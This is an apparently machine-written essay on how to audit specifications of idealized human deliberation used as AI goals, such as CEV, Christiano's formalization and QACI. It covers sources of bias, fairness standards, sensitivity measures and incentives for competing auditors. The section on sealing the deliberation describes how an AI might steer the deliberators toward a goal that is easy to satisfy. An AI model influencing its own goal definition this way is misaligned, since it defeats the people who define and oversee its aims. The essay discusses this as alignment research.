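# Adversarial review of specifications for idealized human deliberation

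## What a specification of idealized deliberation contains

AI alignment is the work of building AI systems that pursue the goals people want them to. Most proposals start from a goal that somebody writes down or that a system learns from examples. A smaller group defines the goal through a deliberation. The designers choose some people, describe favourable conditions for them to think in, and direct the AI to do whatever those people would conclude it should do. The deliberation might take a day or several centuries of subjective time, and it may never physically happen.

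A deliberation specification is the text or formal definition that fixes who deliberates, under what conditions, and how the result becomes the AI's goal. Its drafter has to settle many details that look technical but can bias the conclusion. A group that reads, argues and votes may reach a different conclusion if the drafter changes the membership, the reading list or the voting rule, and once a powerful AI acts on the conclusion, there may be no later chance to correct it. In an adversarial review, the reviewers have a reason or an assignment to find such biases. They may be opponents of the specification or representatives of groups that stand to lose by it.

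### Indirect normativity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general approach the name indirect normativity, and he treats it in the thirteenth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* contrasts it with direct specification: the designer refers to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions and leaves the content open. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, a page on a wiki about alignment, the researcher Paul Christiano writes the idea as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible world w a number:

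U(w) = the rating I would give to w at the end of an idealized process of reflection.

The AI looks for the action with the highest expected U. Nobody can state U in full, so the AI acts on its best estimate of the verdict, as it would with any other unknown quantity. Christiano also offers a variant, U′(a), in which the deliberators rate actions directly. They must then also work out what the expected result of an action means.

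Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) illustrates the motive for idealizing deliberation with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond that is in fact in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his words but fail him, and most people would say that he really wanted box B. The gap between what people ask for and what they really want widens with larger questions. Yudkowsky's later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, warns that if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it their own values, they would have included glorious death in combat.

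A definition of this kind can be exact even though nobody can compute the answer. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the approach, compares it to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100).

### Three specifications

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is the oldest and loosest of the three proposals described here. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what a person would want given a better view of things. CEV extrapolates what each person now alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". The AI then acts where the extrapolated wishes agree.

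Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of a person's extrapolated wish. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is, muddle is how far it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are today. Coherence, the agreement between people's wishes, grows with the number of people who share a wish and the strength of their feeling, and it shrinks under clear opposition. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing something about.

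Yudkowsky intends all this as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure whose first task is to find out what procedure people would want in its place. He changed his mind about part of it while writing, and a later passage of the same essay makes the rules on coherence and influence optional, because if a system starts by requiring compromise, it is very hard to vote to remove that requirement. A reviewer of CEV therefore has to decide which version of the combining rule to review.

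*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Paul Christiano, 2012) presents what Christiano regarded as the first precisely specified goal that an AI could pursue without obviously terrible consequences, though he did not consider it an adequate solution to the control of AI. His forum note *formalizing value extrapolation* and the discussion beneath it describe two components, H and T. H is a mathematical model of a real person's brain, which the definition picks out by searching for a model that explains neuroimaging data from that person. T is an idealized computer without limits, defined as exactly as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

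The modelled person in effect sits at T's terminal and can use T to make a pleasant place to work, create colleagues by copying or emulating people, simulate whole worlds, and study for as long as it takes. The process ends by producing a single number, which the AI aims to make high. The AI can influence this number even though the calculation is fixed, because the deliberators can work out how the AI behaves and set the number as a grade for that behavior.

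The question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), which Tamsin Leake outlined in 2022, starts from a real event. The AI first sends a large file of random data, called the question, to a person at a computer. The person thinks for a day and sends back a file called the answer. The rest of the AI's code starts only after that. The AI's goal refers to the answer this person would have sent if the question file had held something else, such as a request for a good way of scoring actions.

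Leake and Persson, of the alignment group Orthogonal, turned the outline into mathematics. The steps run roughly as follows:

1. Consider many possible universes, each of which unfolds from a starting state under fixed rules.
2. Within each universe, look for the bits that make up the question file. The search uses pairs of programs: f splits a state of the world into the file and everything else, and g reassembles the world with a different file in the same place. Simple and fast pairs get more weight.
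3. Insert the new question, follow the altered world forward, and find the answer file.
4. Read the answer as a piece of formal mathematics that gives every available action a score between 0 and 1.
5. Combine the scoring functions from all the hypotheses. In the simplest version this is a weighted average, Score(a) = Σ p(u)·u(a), where u stands for a scoring function and p(u) for its weight.

The AI then picks an action with a high score. The mathematics also gives the answer access to the values needed to ask the same person further questions, so one day of thought can become a long chain of days. Leake and Persson mark step 5 as provisional and name a bargaining rule as the alternative to the average.

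### The parts, and how each can tilt the result

In each case the drafter has eight matters to settle, if only by leaving one blank.

| Part | CEV | Christiano's formalization | QACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the human is identified | A model of each mind, as detailed as the task needs | A model fitted to scans of one brain | The place of a file within a mathematical model of the universe |
| Who takes part | Everyone alive | One person, who may create others | Whoever sat at the computer |
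| Environment and tools | Better knowledge and faster thought, setting left open | A computer without limits | An ordinary day at an ordinary computer |
| Information and its order | Which desires should count comes first, then what people want | Whatever the person chooses to study | The new question, then whatever earlier answers pass on |
| Contact between participants | Extrapolated along with the people | As much as the person creates | None in the basic version beyond text passed along |
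| Stopping rule | No fixed length; distant results lose force | When the person produces a result | One day per question; a chain ends when an answer declares it finished |
| Combining views | Breadth and strength of agreement, with objections easier to sustain | Left to the deliberators | An average or a bargain |
| Reading the output | Action where wishes agree, or a new procedure | A number to make high | Text evaluated as mathematics |

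*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as its example for the identification of the human. A hungry person is less charitable and reasons less well, so a modeller has good reason to leave hunger out of the brain model. But sympathy for others rests partly on being able to suffer as they do, so a modelled person who cannot go hungry might, after some centuries of reflection, care less about people who can.

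The choice of whom to include in the deliberation tilts the result, even when the drafter can defend that choice. Suppose a small group strongly wants to protect animals and everyone else is indifferent. If only living humans are included, the group has to use some of its bargaining strength to protect animals, which it might not have to do if mammals were included too. Arbital defends including only living humans as fair to people who do not share the group's concern, and adds that the extrapolated wishes of animals could turn out to be very strange.

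Christiano's modelled person has a computer without limits in their room, and would soon infer from it that the situation was hypothetical. In the discussion under *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano concedes that such a discovery would change his own view of how much people in hypothetical situations matter. Another participant adds that if human values are partly selfish, the simulated deliberators may end up directing the AI to serve them instead of the biological humans outside.

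The order of information can by itself decide a question. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, a pattern that psychologists have produced in experiments. If this person compares two toppings and then compares the winner with the third, the topping introduced last always wins, so whoever sets the order determines the choice. For example, starting with onions and pineapple leads to mushrooms, while starting with pineapple and mushrooms leads to onions.

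Participants who deliberate together influence each other through status as well as argument. A questioner under *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* observes that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings, especially the status games they are playing, and that some of these games may make people want to freeze their views against further reflection. A specification that lets those games continue during the deliberation favours doctrines that already have prestige. Isolating the participants would also bias the result. Yudkowsky wrote the clause about growing up together because he thinks that social forces contribute to kindness, and that someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently.

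In a thought experiment relevant to stopping rules, Yudkowsky imagines devout al-Qaeda programmers who must advise an atheist on how to build a superintelligence. They would ask for the extrapolation to run past today's muddled disagreements, far enough (they believe) for everyone to see the truth of Islam. Parties want a late stop if they expect further deliberation to favor their view, and an early one if their support depends on people's present convictions.

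The combining rule in CEV makes it easier for people to block a change than to bring one about. Yudkowsky chose this rule out of caution, but it still biases the outcome toward the status quo.

A specification's rule for interpreting output can exclude a participant entirely. In QACI, an answer that does not parse as formal mathematics of the right type contributes nothing, and Leake and Persson then rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. Suppose that in 90% of the cases considered, the person would reply in ordinary prose that the question needs more time, and in the other 10% would write a valid formula. After rescaling, the formulas receive all the weight, so the specification favours confident conclusions that can be expressed formally.

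### Sealing the deliberation, and what sealing leaves open

An AI that pursues the conclusion of a deliberation has a reason to meddle with it, because the AI would do very well by its own measure if it could lead the people deliberating to a conclusion that is easy to satisfy. A sealed deliberation is a specified deliberation that the AI pursuing its result is not supposed to influence.

QACI relies on timing to isolate the deliberation from the AI. The person's day is over before the AI's main code starts, so short of exotic effects the AI cannot alter it. For Christiano's proposal, a participant in the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation* argues that the initial program should take no input from the AI and should output its result blindly. The deliberators may still decide to simulate the AI or reason about what it would do, and another participant worries that the AI could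 exploit this to get a definition that is easy to maximize. The reply is that the AI is supposed to affect the number but should not affect the people preparing its definition. On this view, the deliberators have to maintain part of the isolation themselves by not running a dangerous AI on their own unlimited computer.

CEV does the least to isolate the deliberation from the AI's influence. The extrapolation predicts what people in the future will regret, and the AI's own actions shape that future. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that he was still working on the order of evaluation needed to prevent this circularity.

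Even with a perfect seal, someone could still steer the result in two ways, both involving what people do before the AI acts.

Drafting the specification is one way to influence the outcome. Yudkowsky says the programmers' choices will make huge differences, whether the programmers like it or not. Letting the deliberators rewrite the procedure may not undo this, because different starting points can lead to different final procedures, each of which looks best by its own standard. A drafter can also try several versions and keep the one whose outcome they like, and the published text need not mention the others. Yudkowsky calls this gerrymandering and measures it in bits. Choosing freely among n acceptable versions gives a drafter log₂ n bits of influence over the future. He would tolerate three attempts, or about 1.6 bits, but warns against sixteen, or 4 bits.

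The other route is the implementation. Somebody has to turn words such as "knew more" into a working model, and every model simplifies. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* mainly objects that Christiano's proposal moves the value decisions into decisions about the model, where few people will think to look for them. Yudkowsky notes that programmers may want to avoid simulating people in such detail that the simulations become conscious. He worries that this restriction could bias the extrapolation systematically, or block it on particular moral questions, including which simulations are conscious. Leake and Persson's more formal proposal has similar gaps, since it describes some components, including a cryptographic function, only by the requirements they must meet and leaves a future programmer to supply the rest.

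Malice is not needed on either route. A drafter with an agenda and a programmer in a hurry can produce the same tilt.

### Who reviews what

Reviewers can examine a specification's wording or its behaviour. In text review, they study the text without carrying out the deliberation. In a trial run, people carry out a smaller or shorter deliberation to see how the specification behaves. In the full run, the AI that is meant to follow the result either carries out or predicts the deliberation as specified. Text review applies mostly to the drafting route. Reviewing the implementation route requires comparing the model or code with the text and holding trial runs.

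Two kinds of reviewer attack the specification. A competing-party auditor represents a group with a stake in the outcome, and the organisers match them against auditors with opposed stakes. In a review of CEV's membership, for example, one auditor might speak for people who want animals protected and another for those who would rather spend the world's resources elsewhere. An appointed opponent argues against the specification regardless of their own view, so that someone challenges a clause even when no reviewer dislikes it.

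Either of them may produce a finding, which is a recorded claim that a specific clause shifts the outcome in a specific direction by a stated mechanism. An example is "The stopping rule favours parties whose support is strongest at the outset, because it ends the deliberation before people have had time to change their minds." "The stopping rule is unfair" does not qualify because it gives no direction or mechanism. An adjudicator, who may be one person or a panel, decides whether the finding stands. If it does, the text goes back to the drafter.

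Some findings require reviewers to measure the outcome distribution, which is the probability of each conclusion that the specified deliberation could reach. Reviewers compare the original specification with a neutral variant, which differs only in something that everyone agreed beforehand should not matter, such as the order of two readings. Sensitivity is how far the outcome distribution moves between the two. In the pizza example, one agenda puts all the probability on mushrooms and another puts all of it on onions. If the parties had agreed beforehand that the order of comparison was irrelevant, the sensitivity would be at its maximum.

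### How much of the evidence is direct

Nobody appears to have organised an adversarial review of a complete deliberation specification, partly because hardly any complete specifications exist. CEV is a prose sketch, and the QACI mathematics still has provisional steps. The direct evidence comes from individuals who criticised particular proposals on their own initiative, in forum essays such as *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, in the comments under Christiano's note, and on personal blogs. These were all text reviews, with no opposing party to answer the critics and no adjudicator, and the critics reasoned about outcome distributions without measuring any.

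One of these criticisms is nearly a finding. Bostrom had suggested that conflicting views could bargain in a kind of parliament, with a fallback lottery that makes a random member dictator if talks fail. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this fallback favours members who want to harm the others. Suppose that 1% of the members sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and that such a hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary member, which is slightly worse than nothing. The 99% would therefore give up the whole future to avoid the lottery, and the 1% could demand that they do so. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection as sufficient reason to drop the lottery. He wrote that people who cannot reliably spot such a fault, potentially including himself,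 are not fit to implement CEV.

Here one outside reader found a serious fault in a combining rule by reading only the text. The case doesn't indicate how many faults remain, or whether a matched set of auditors would have caught this one sooner.

The evidence on organised review, assigned opposition and measured sensitivity has to come from settings where people or AI models review other documents, or deliberate on ordinary questions for hours or days. Evidence about reading and disputing a text should carry over fairly well, since a deliberation specification is also a text with interested parties. Evidence about how deliberations turn out carries over less well, because the participants are real people in familiar surroundings and none has deliberated for as long as a century.

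## Deciding what will count as a bias

Cederborg's objection to the fallback lottery was easy to accept because everyone already agreed that a hell for 99% of humanity is a bad result. Reviewers of a deliberation specification will seldom have such agreement to rely on. For example, an auditor might complain that the reading list pushes participants toward one view of animal welfare. The drafter can reply that the right answer is defined as whatever the participants conclude after reading that list, so the list can't push them away from the right answer.

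Bias usually means a systematic departure from the truth. A court is biased in this sense if it convicts innocent defendants from one group more often than those from another, because each defendant either did or did not commit the crime. When a deliberation defines the goal, there is no independent right answer to compare its result with. A lottery has no right winner either, but people can still judge whether it was rigged by asking whether every ticket had the same chance and who controlled the draw. A reviewer needs similar grounds for complaint about a deliberation, and the parties have to agree on them in advance.

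### Faults visible from outside

In a discussion under his *Why we need a theory of human values*, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong lists ways Christiano's proposal could fail. Social pressure among the deliberators could turn bad, or the artificial environment could twist them in ways nobody can yet predict. They could also choose a "siren world", a future that looks wonderful on inspection but is actually terrible. Armstrong argues that we cannot use the process as our definition of human values, because we can describe these failures from outside it. Anyone who finds the list worrying already has some standards of their own, even if they could not write them down.

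A defender replies in the same discussion that the idealized humans can also examine the process from outside. They can develop a theory of what might go wrong, quarantine part of the process, and study how the people in it behave. On this view, the deliberators will eventually notice and fix any fault that could be fixed by noticing it in a running system.

Armstrong calls this an almost fully general counterargument, since any problem can be left to wiser versions of ourselves. He does not trust idealized versions of other people to think of the problems he thought of, or to do so before they have altered themselves. Other people will also think of problems he missed. Including many different people in the deliberation would help, but it would also make harmful social dynamics more likely. He concludes that many people should look for flaws before anyone implements the scheme.

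The defender's reply works for faults that leave the deliberators' judgment intact. If the deliberators find in the third year that their voting rule is clumsy, they can replace it. The reply fails for faults that change the people who would have to notice them. For example, a group that has spent a century competing for status may come to think that status is what matters, and then nobody in it will report a problem. Reviewers working before the run should spend most of their effort on this second kind of fault.

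Outside standards also have limits. Armstrong compares the ways of reading someone's values (what they choose, what they say, what they regret) to weather instruments in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind, cloud and temperature always change together there, so any one of them is enough to identify the weather. In a town with more varied weather, they don't always change together, and one is no longer enough. Similarly, our sense of what a fair discussion looks like comes from discussions that last hours or months, and we should trust it less for one that lasts a thousand years.

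### Whether any idealization is privileged

If philosophers could show that one way of idealizing people is correct, reviewers could measure every specification against it. David Enoch argues in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that people who base value on idealized desires cannot even justify idealizing. David Sobel sets out this argument and answers it in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009).

Enoch's main comparison is with changing a watch's battery. People do this because the time does not depend on the watch, and a watch in good order tracks it better. If the watch's reading made it three o'clock, nobody would have that reason to change the battery. Likewise, giving people more information makes sense if their desires track an independent truth about what is good for them. But if their desires create that truth, the improvements look like a way to get answers the theorist already liked. Enoch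 makes an exception for theorists who openly propose a revised concept of value. A drafter can use this exception, since a drafter is proposing a goal and need not analyse what people ordinarily mean by "good", but still has to give the affected people reasons for the choice.

Sobel replies that someone who wants an option because they misunderstand it in a sense wants something else, the option as they imagine it, and that information corrects this without any appeal to a right answer. Sobel's example is a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The tester cleanses the person's palate between samples, makes sure they are equally hungry each time, and varies the order of the flavours. The test can be double-blind, so that nobody involved, including the designer, is aiming at a particular flavour.

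This example is useful to a reviewer because each of those precautions makes sense to people who don't know which flavour will win. Sobel admits that it gives little support outside matters of taste. He also recalls a difficulty from his earlier work, that nobody can know what all of their possible first kisses would be like, because having one changes what the next would be like. Reading lists have the same problem, since a participant can read only one of the books first. A reviewer therefore has to compare reading orders across different people, or across copies of the same person.

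Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) considers three possible sources of a privileged idealization and finds problems with all of them.

One way to decide what counts as a bias is to appeal to facts about the world, and the most promising version of this idea is to give people full information. But a being with full information would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy, and its values might still depend on the order in which it learned things. Any further requirement, such as empathy or a calm mood, brings in a value judgment. Carlsmith asks what could count as an evaluative bias if there is no independent evaluative truth.

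Another option is to decide what counts as a bias by people's present preferences about how to be idealized. But people are often torn about those too, and Carlsmith compares people in this position to a group that cannot agree on a voting procedure and decides to vote on it.

The remaining standard is the preferences people would have once idealized, but nearly any process can meet it. If someone could brainwash a person into caring only about making paperclips, they could probably also get that person to regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. The deliberators' approval of the procedure at the end is therefore almost no evidence that it was fair.

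Carlsmith still sees some limits, since he thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealized selves would try to maximize helium or eat as many bricks as they could. People who disagree about the best voting rule can still all reject one that makes everybody lose horribly. Parties to a review may likewise agree on what to exclude long before they agree on what is ideal.

Enoch, Sobel and Carlsmith write mostly about a single person's values. Their arguments apply directly to specifications like Christiano's, which start from one person, and their doubts probably apply with more force to groups. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that the early steps of idealizing a group can change the balance of power within it.

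### Pitfalls and judgment calls

Without a privileged idealization, reviewers need another way to sort the clauses they dislike. A distinction in Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* helps. Gloor imagines a person reflecting on their values in a comfortable house, with an AI adviser and virtual-reality experiments, and separates the pitfalls of this arrangement from the judgment calls it requires.

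A pitfall is a fault that the designer could avoid, at least in theory. In one of Gloor's examples, a person asks for an experiment on different kinds of pleasure, then spends centuries in pleasure simulations and forgets why they came. In another, an outsider simulates the whole environment to influence its result. A person might also find the environment so alienating that they commit to some set of values just to finish.

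A judgment call is a choice that the designer has to make and that affects the result whichever option they pick. A person who reflects alone may become lonely and bored, which could affect their conclusions, while a person with companions may grow sympathetic to the companions' values. Removing competition for status might make people think more carefully, or it might let them drift into values that could never motivate them in ordinary life. A person may feel less urgency about poverty and illness in a house where nobody is poor or ill. The designer also has to decide what the person reads first.

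Reviewers should handle a pitfall as an ordinary finding. They name the clause and the mechanism, and the finding stays open until the drafter repairs the clause or adds a safeguard. Demanding the removal of a judgment call makes no sense, because whatever replaces it will also steer the result. Reviewers should instead establish which way and how far each option steers the result, and have the drafter record the choice with a reason. They can also ask whether the specification could use more than one option, for example by having half of the groups deliberate in isolation and half in company.

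If the groups still reach very different conclusions, there may be nothing to correct. Gloor calls a person's values under-defined when small changes in the setup lead them to adopt very different values with equal confidence. In that case, the reviewer should report that the specification doesn't settle the question, and shouldn't call one result a distortion of the other, because nobody has a right answer to compare them against.

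People can disagree about whether something is a pitfall or a judgment call. Gloor lists AI advisers under both. How an adviser words its advice is a judgment call, since it has to word it somehow, but an adviser that thinks it knows people's values better than they do is a pitfall. Carlsmith gives a harder example, in which an altruist learns that a novel containing no false statements regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to them. The altruist would call this brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. Carlsmith considers whether persuasion is suspect when it would have worked whatever the content. But people become attached to their home towns in much the same way, and the test would not flag this novel, which works because of its content. I see no neutral rule for deciding such cases, so the parties have to decide them before anyone reads the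 novel.

### Four standards

Reviewers can use at least four standards that do not require a known right answer.

| Standard | Question for the reviewer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance under neutral variants | Does the outcome distribution stay the same when something irrelevant changes? | A tilt that all the variants share |
| Equal treatment of parties | If two parties traded places, would their chances trade places too? | Anyone who is not on the list of parties |
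| No advantage to the drafter | Does the drafter's version help the drafter's side more than the neutral variants do? | An accidental tilt toward somebody else |
| Acceptance by those affected | Do people who disagree about the answer accept the procedure? | Faults that people do not understand |

The closest model for invariance comes from research on fair classification. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, considered organisations that sort people, such as a university choosing whom to admit. They require that similar applicants get similar probabilities of each decision:

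D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two applicants, M(x) is the probability of each outcome for x, D is the distance between two such distributions, and d is how different the applicants are for the purpose at hand. In a review, x and y are two versions of a specification, and M(x) is the outcome distribution for version x. The parties set d to zero, or to a small tolerance, for any two versions that differ only in irrelevant ways.

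The main difficulty is choosing d. Dwork and colleagues want it to be public and open to debate, and they expect that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, so the organisation doing the sorting would not choose it alone. Likewise, the drafter of a specification should not decide which variants a review treats as neutral. The mathematics applies unchanged, but the choice of d carries over less well, because a lender can investigate whether two applicants are equally creditworthy, whereas two reading orders are equivalent only if people agree to treat them that way.

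Equal treatment is easier to check from the text. A reviewer swaps the parties' names throughout and looks for anything that changes, such as seats, speaking time or the right to add readings. This test misses unequal rules that name no party, such as CEV's tilt toward the status quo. Equal treatment also differs from equal success. A deliberation that let every party win equally often, regardless of their arguments, would be useless. Dwork and colleagues give several examples in which groups receive each decision at the same rates but individuals are treated blatantly unfairly.

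The classic remedy for the drafter's advantage is to keep the drafter from knowing which choices would benefit them. In John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, people choose principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or idea of a good life, so nobody can design principles to favour their own condition. A real drafter knows all of these things, but may not know what the deliberation will conclude. Sobel makes a similar point against the charge that philosophers rig their idealizations, arguing that someone who wanted a particular answer would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose answer is so hard to predict. This defence is weaker if the drafter can hold trial runs or ask an AI model for a forecast.

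Acceptance is the only one of the four that organisations have tried on a large scale for rules that govern an AI. Anthropic (2023) asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which Anthropic turned into 75 principles. Most statements drew broad agreement, although the software also found two groups with different opinions. The participants were judging principles such as honesty, which people can assess immediately. The effects of a combining rule are harder to see, so acceptance of a deliberation specification would mean less unless the voters first heard the reviewers' findings.

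Wide acceptance of a principle doesn't show that it is neutral either. An essay in Lawfare interprets the more recent constitution for Anthropic's model Claude as an attempt to find principles that people with different worldviews can all accept. It adds that Anthropic describes the framework as "not fully neutral".

The standards can conflict. People might knowingly accept CEV's rule favoring the status quo because they fear rash changes, and the rule would then meet the standard of acceptance but fail equal treatment. I think acceptance should then take priority, provided that the people the rule disadvantages also accept it. The other standards depend on acceptance, since people have to agree on what is irrelevant and who counts as a party.

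### Measuring sensitivity and the drafter's advantage

Sensitivity needs an exact definition if people are to argue about numbers. A suitable one is the total variation distance, which is also one of the distances that Dwork and colleagues use. For two outcome distributions P and Q,

sensitivity = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|,

where the sum runs over every possible conclusion a. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no conclusion in common.

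In an invented example, a deliberation chooses between options A and B after the participants read two reports. In the drafter's order, A wins 60% of runs and B wins 40%. In the reverse order, A wins 45% and B wins 55%. The sensitivity is ½ (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) notes that with only two possible conclusions, the distance is the difference between the two probabilities of A. A real measurement would need enough runs to rule out chance.

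In the example, something the parties had called irrelevant changes how often A wins by 15 percentage points, though the example doesn't show whether A "should" win 60% of the time or 45%. To turn this into a finding, the reviewer states which option is favoured and why: "Placing the cost report first favours option A, because participants then judge the other report by its costs."

When there are more than two possible conclusions, reviewers should compare the whole distribution. Suppose deliberation reaches conclusion A half the time in either order, but changing the order lowers B from 40% to 10% and raises C from 10% to 40%. A reviewer who checked only A would miss this 30-point sensitivity to order.

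The drafter's advantage, by contrast, measures how much the drafter's choice of version helped their own side. It is the probability of the drafter's preferred conclusion under the chosen version, minus its average probability over all the neutral variants, including the chosen one. In the example, the average for A is (60 + 45) / 2 = 52.5%, so a drafter who prefers A has an advantage of 60 − 52.5 = 7.5 points. The order is just as influential if the drafter prefers B, but the advantage is then −7.5 points, so the choice hardly looks like a trick.

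The drafter gains more when there are more acceptable orders to choose from. If there were ten, and A won 60% of runs in one of them and 45% in the other nine, the average would be 46.5% and the advantage 13.5 points. This advantage measures how far the drafter's choice raised A's win rate above the average, whereas Yudkowsky's measure in bits counts how many options the drafter had.

Tossing a coin for the order after the text is final removes the drafter's advantage. The sensitivity to order is still 15 points, so the toss now affects the result as much as the drafter's choice did. Having half of the participants read one report first and half read the other first might reduce this dependence, but that would be a new specification that reviewers would have to measure separately.

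Total variation distance gives little weight to rare disasters. If a variant raises the probability of a catastrophic conclusion from 0.1% to 1%, the sensitivity may be under one point even though the catastrophe has become ten times as likely. Dwork and colleagues describe another distance, based on the largest ratio between any conclusion's probabilities with and without the variant. Reviewers should report this distance as well when some conclusions would be terrible.

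The other weakness is that the result depends on where reviewers measure. Dwork and colleagues note that processing the outcomes further cannot increase the distance between two distributions. This guarantee doesn't cover a rule that discards some outcomes and rescales the rest, as QACI does with answers that are not valid mathematics. Suppose 90% of answers are invalid in either order. In one order, 6% of all answers are valid and for A, and 4% are valid and for B. In the other order, these figures are swapped. Rescaling turns the 6% and 4% into 60% and 40%, so the sensitivity rises from 2 points to 20. Reviewers should therefore measure sensitivity after rescaling, using the distribution that reaches the AI.

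### Fixing the standard before anyone sees an outcome

The verdict on the 60% and 45% in the example depends on the baseline. A critic who compares the drafter's order with its reverse reports a tilt of 15 points, while one who compares it with the average reports 7.5. The drafter can say that the chosen order is the natural one and therefore the proper baseline, which makes the tilt zero. All three calculations are correct, so if the parties choose a baseline after seeing the figures, each will choose the one that suits it, and the adjudicator will have no principled way to decide between them. Choosing the tolerance afterward causes the same problem, because with a 15-point tilt the specification would fail under a limit of 10 points and pass under a limit of 20.

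Choosing tests late also produces false alarms. Suppose the losing side can pick from ten independent tests, and each wrongly flags a sound specification one time in twenty. The chance that at least one flags it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A drafter can exploit the same freedom by publishing only the tests that the specification passed.

Before the first trial run, the parties should write down the neutral variants, the list of parties, the baseline, the tolerance, and the distance they will use. Whoever designs the tests should know as little about the result as Sobel's ice-cream tester does.

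A serious objection is that people learn about procedures from their results, and are sometimes right to. Carlsmith notes that someone who endorses a method of reflection, then discovers that it would make them give up a value they cherish, may reasonably doubt the method. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* makes the related point that if you could predict that you would want to adjust a definition after more discussion, you would not want to be stuck with the first version a million years later.

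The parties can partly settle what counts as a bias by listing in advance the conclusions that would be evidence of a fault, such as a decision to torture a minority. If one of these appeared, the review would reopen under a rule that everybody had accepted. For surprises that nobody listed, the parties can revise the standard, provided they record the old one, apply the new one to every variant, and test it on fresh runs. It would also help if the people revising it did not know which side the change would benefit.

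## Auditors who represent competing parties

Even after people agree on a standard, somebody has to look for faults by tracing how the voting rule interacts with the stopping rule, or by paying for trial runs. A reviewer who already likes the specification has little reason to make that effort. People with something to lose are more likely to gather evidence, although neutral people may judge it more fairly.

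Stephenson (2011), in the *Harvard Law Review*, gives an example with three appeal judges who decide by majority. Each judge values a correct decision at 100 and a wrong one at 0. Any of them can do extra work to find the correct answer and prove it to the others, but this subtracts 40 from that judge's total. If all three think after a quick look that there is a 75% chance the lower court was right, they can uphold its decision and expect 75. A judge who did the work would end up with 100 − 40 = 60, so nobody does it. If a judge who puts the probability at 25% replaces one of them, the new judge expects only 25 from the majority's decision and gains by doing the work.

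Reviewers who all like a specification are in the same position as the first three judges. Adding more of them makes things worse, because each can hope someone else will do the work. Even if the work cost only 20, a judge would rather leave it to a colleague and collect the full 100.

A dissenter's incentive to provide information depends on how the majority will use it. Stephenson notes that a minority judge will keep quiet if the others could use new information to move the ruling even further from the outcome that judge prefers. An auditor for a religious minority might hesitate to measure which readings weaken people's faith, since a hostile drafter could use the result to bias the specification further against that faith. The parties therefore need to commit beforehand to what they will do with a result, for example by agreeing on how large an effect they will tolerate.

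Stephenson's example and the economic models below assume there is a fact to discover, such as whether a chemical is dangerous. In a review, the agreed standard defines the fact, such as whether swapping two readings moves the outcome by more than the tolerance. The models apply to questions like this one, but they are of little use for judgment calls, where the parties disagree about what they want.

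### When rivalry brings out the facts

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. The parties in their model already have the information and can withhold it but not forge it.

A well-informed decision-maker who understands the parties' motives may not need competition between them to get the relevant information. Suppose an adjudicator knows that the drafter has measured how much the reading order changes the outcome, and assumes the worst if the drafter withholds the figure. A drafter with a low figure will therefore publish it. A drafter with a middling figure will publish too, to avoid being taken for the worst case. Only a drafter with the worst figure has nothing to gain by publishing.

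Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between parties is not generally enough when the decision-maker is less sophisticated, though it can work if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. As the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica restate it, the condition for full disclosure is that at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is. In a review, every bias the text might contain should therefore harm the interests of at least one participating party. An adjudicator can't make up for a missing party by being sceptical, because nobody has experience of a deliberation that lasts a century, and the adjudicator may not know what the drafter could have measured.

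*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an adversarial procedure, in which the parties to a dispute bring their cases to an arbitrator, with an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates alone. Shin proved that the adversarial procedure is strictly better in the model, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule about who loses when nobody proves anything.

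In an invented example, a clause is equally likely to be neutral or tilted. The drafter has an 80% chance of knowing which, and a rival auditor has a 40% chance. Each shows evidence only if it helps their side. If the clause is neutral, both stay silent only when the drafter doesn't know, which is 20% of the time. If it is tilted, both stay silent only when the auditor doesn't know, which is 60% of the time. Silence therefore makes a tilt three times as likely as neutrality, so the adjudicator should rule against the drafter. That ruling is wrong only if the clause is neutral and the drafter couldn't prove it, which happens in 10% of all cases. A neutral investigator who knew the truth 60% of the time, the average of the two parties, would have to guess in the other 40% and would be wrong in 20% of all cases.

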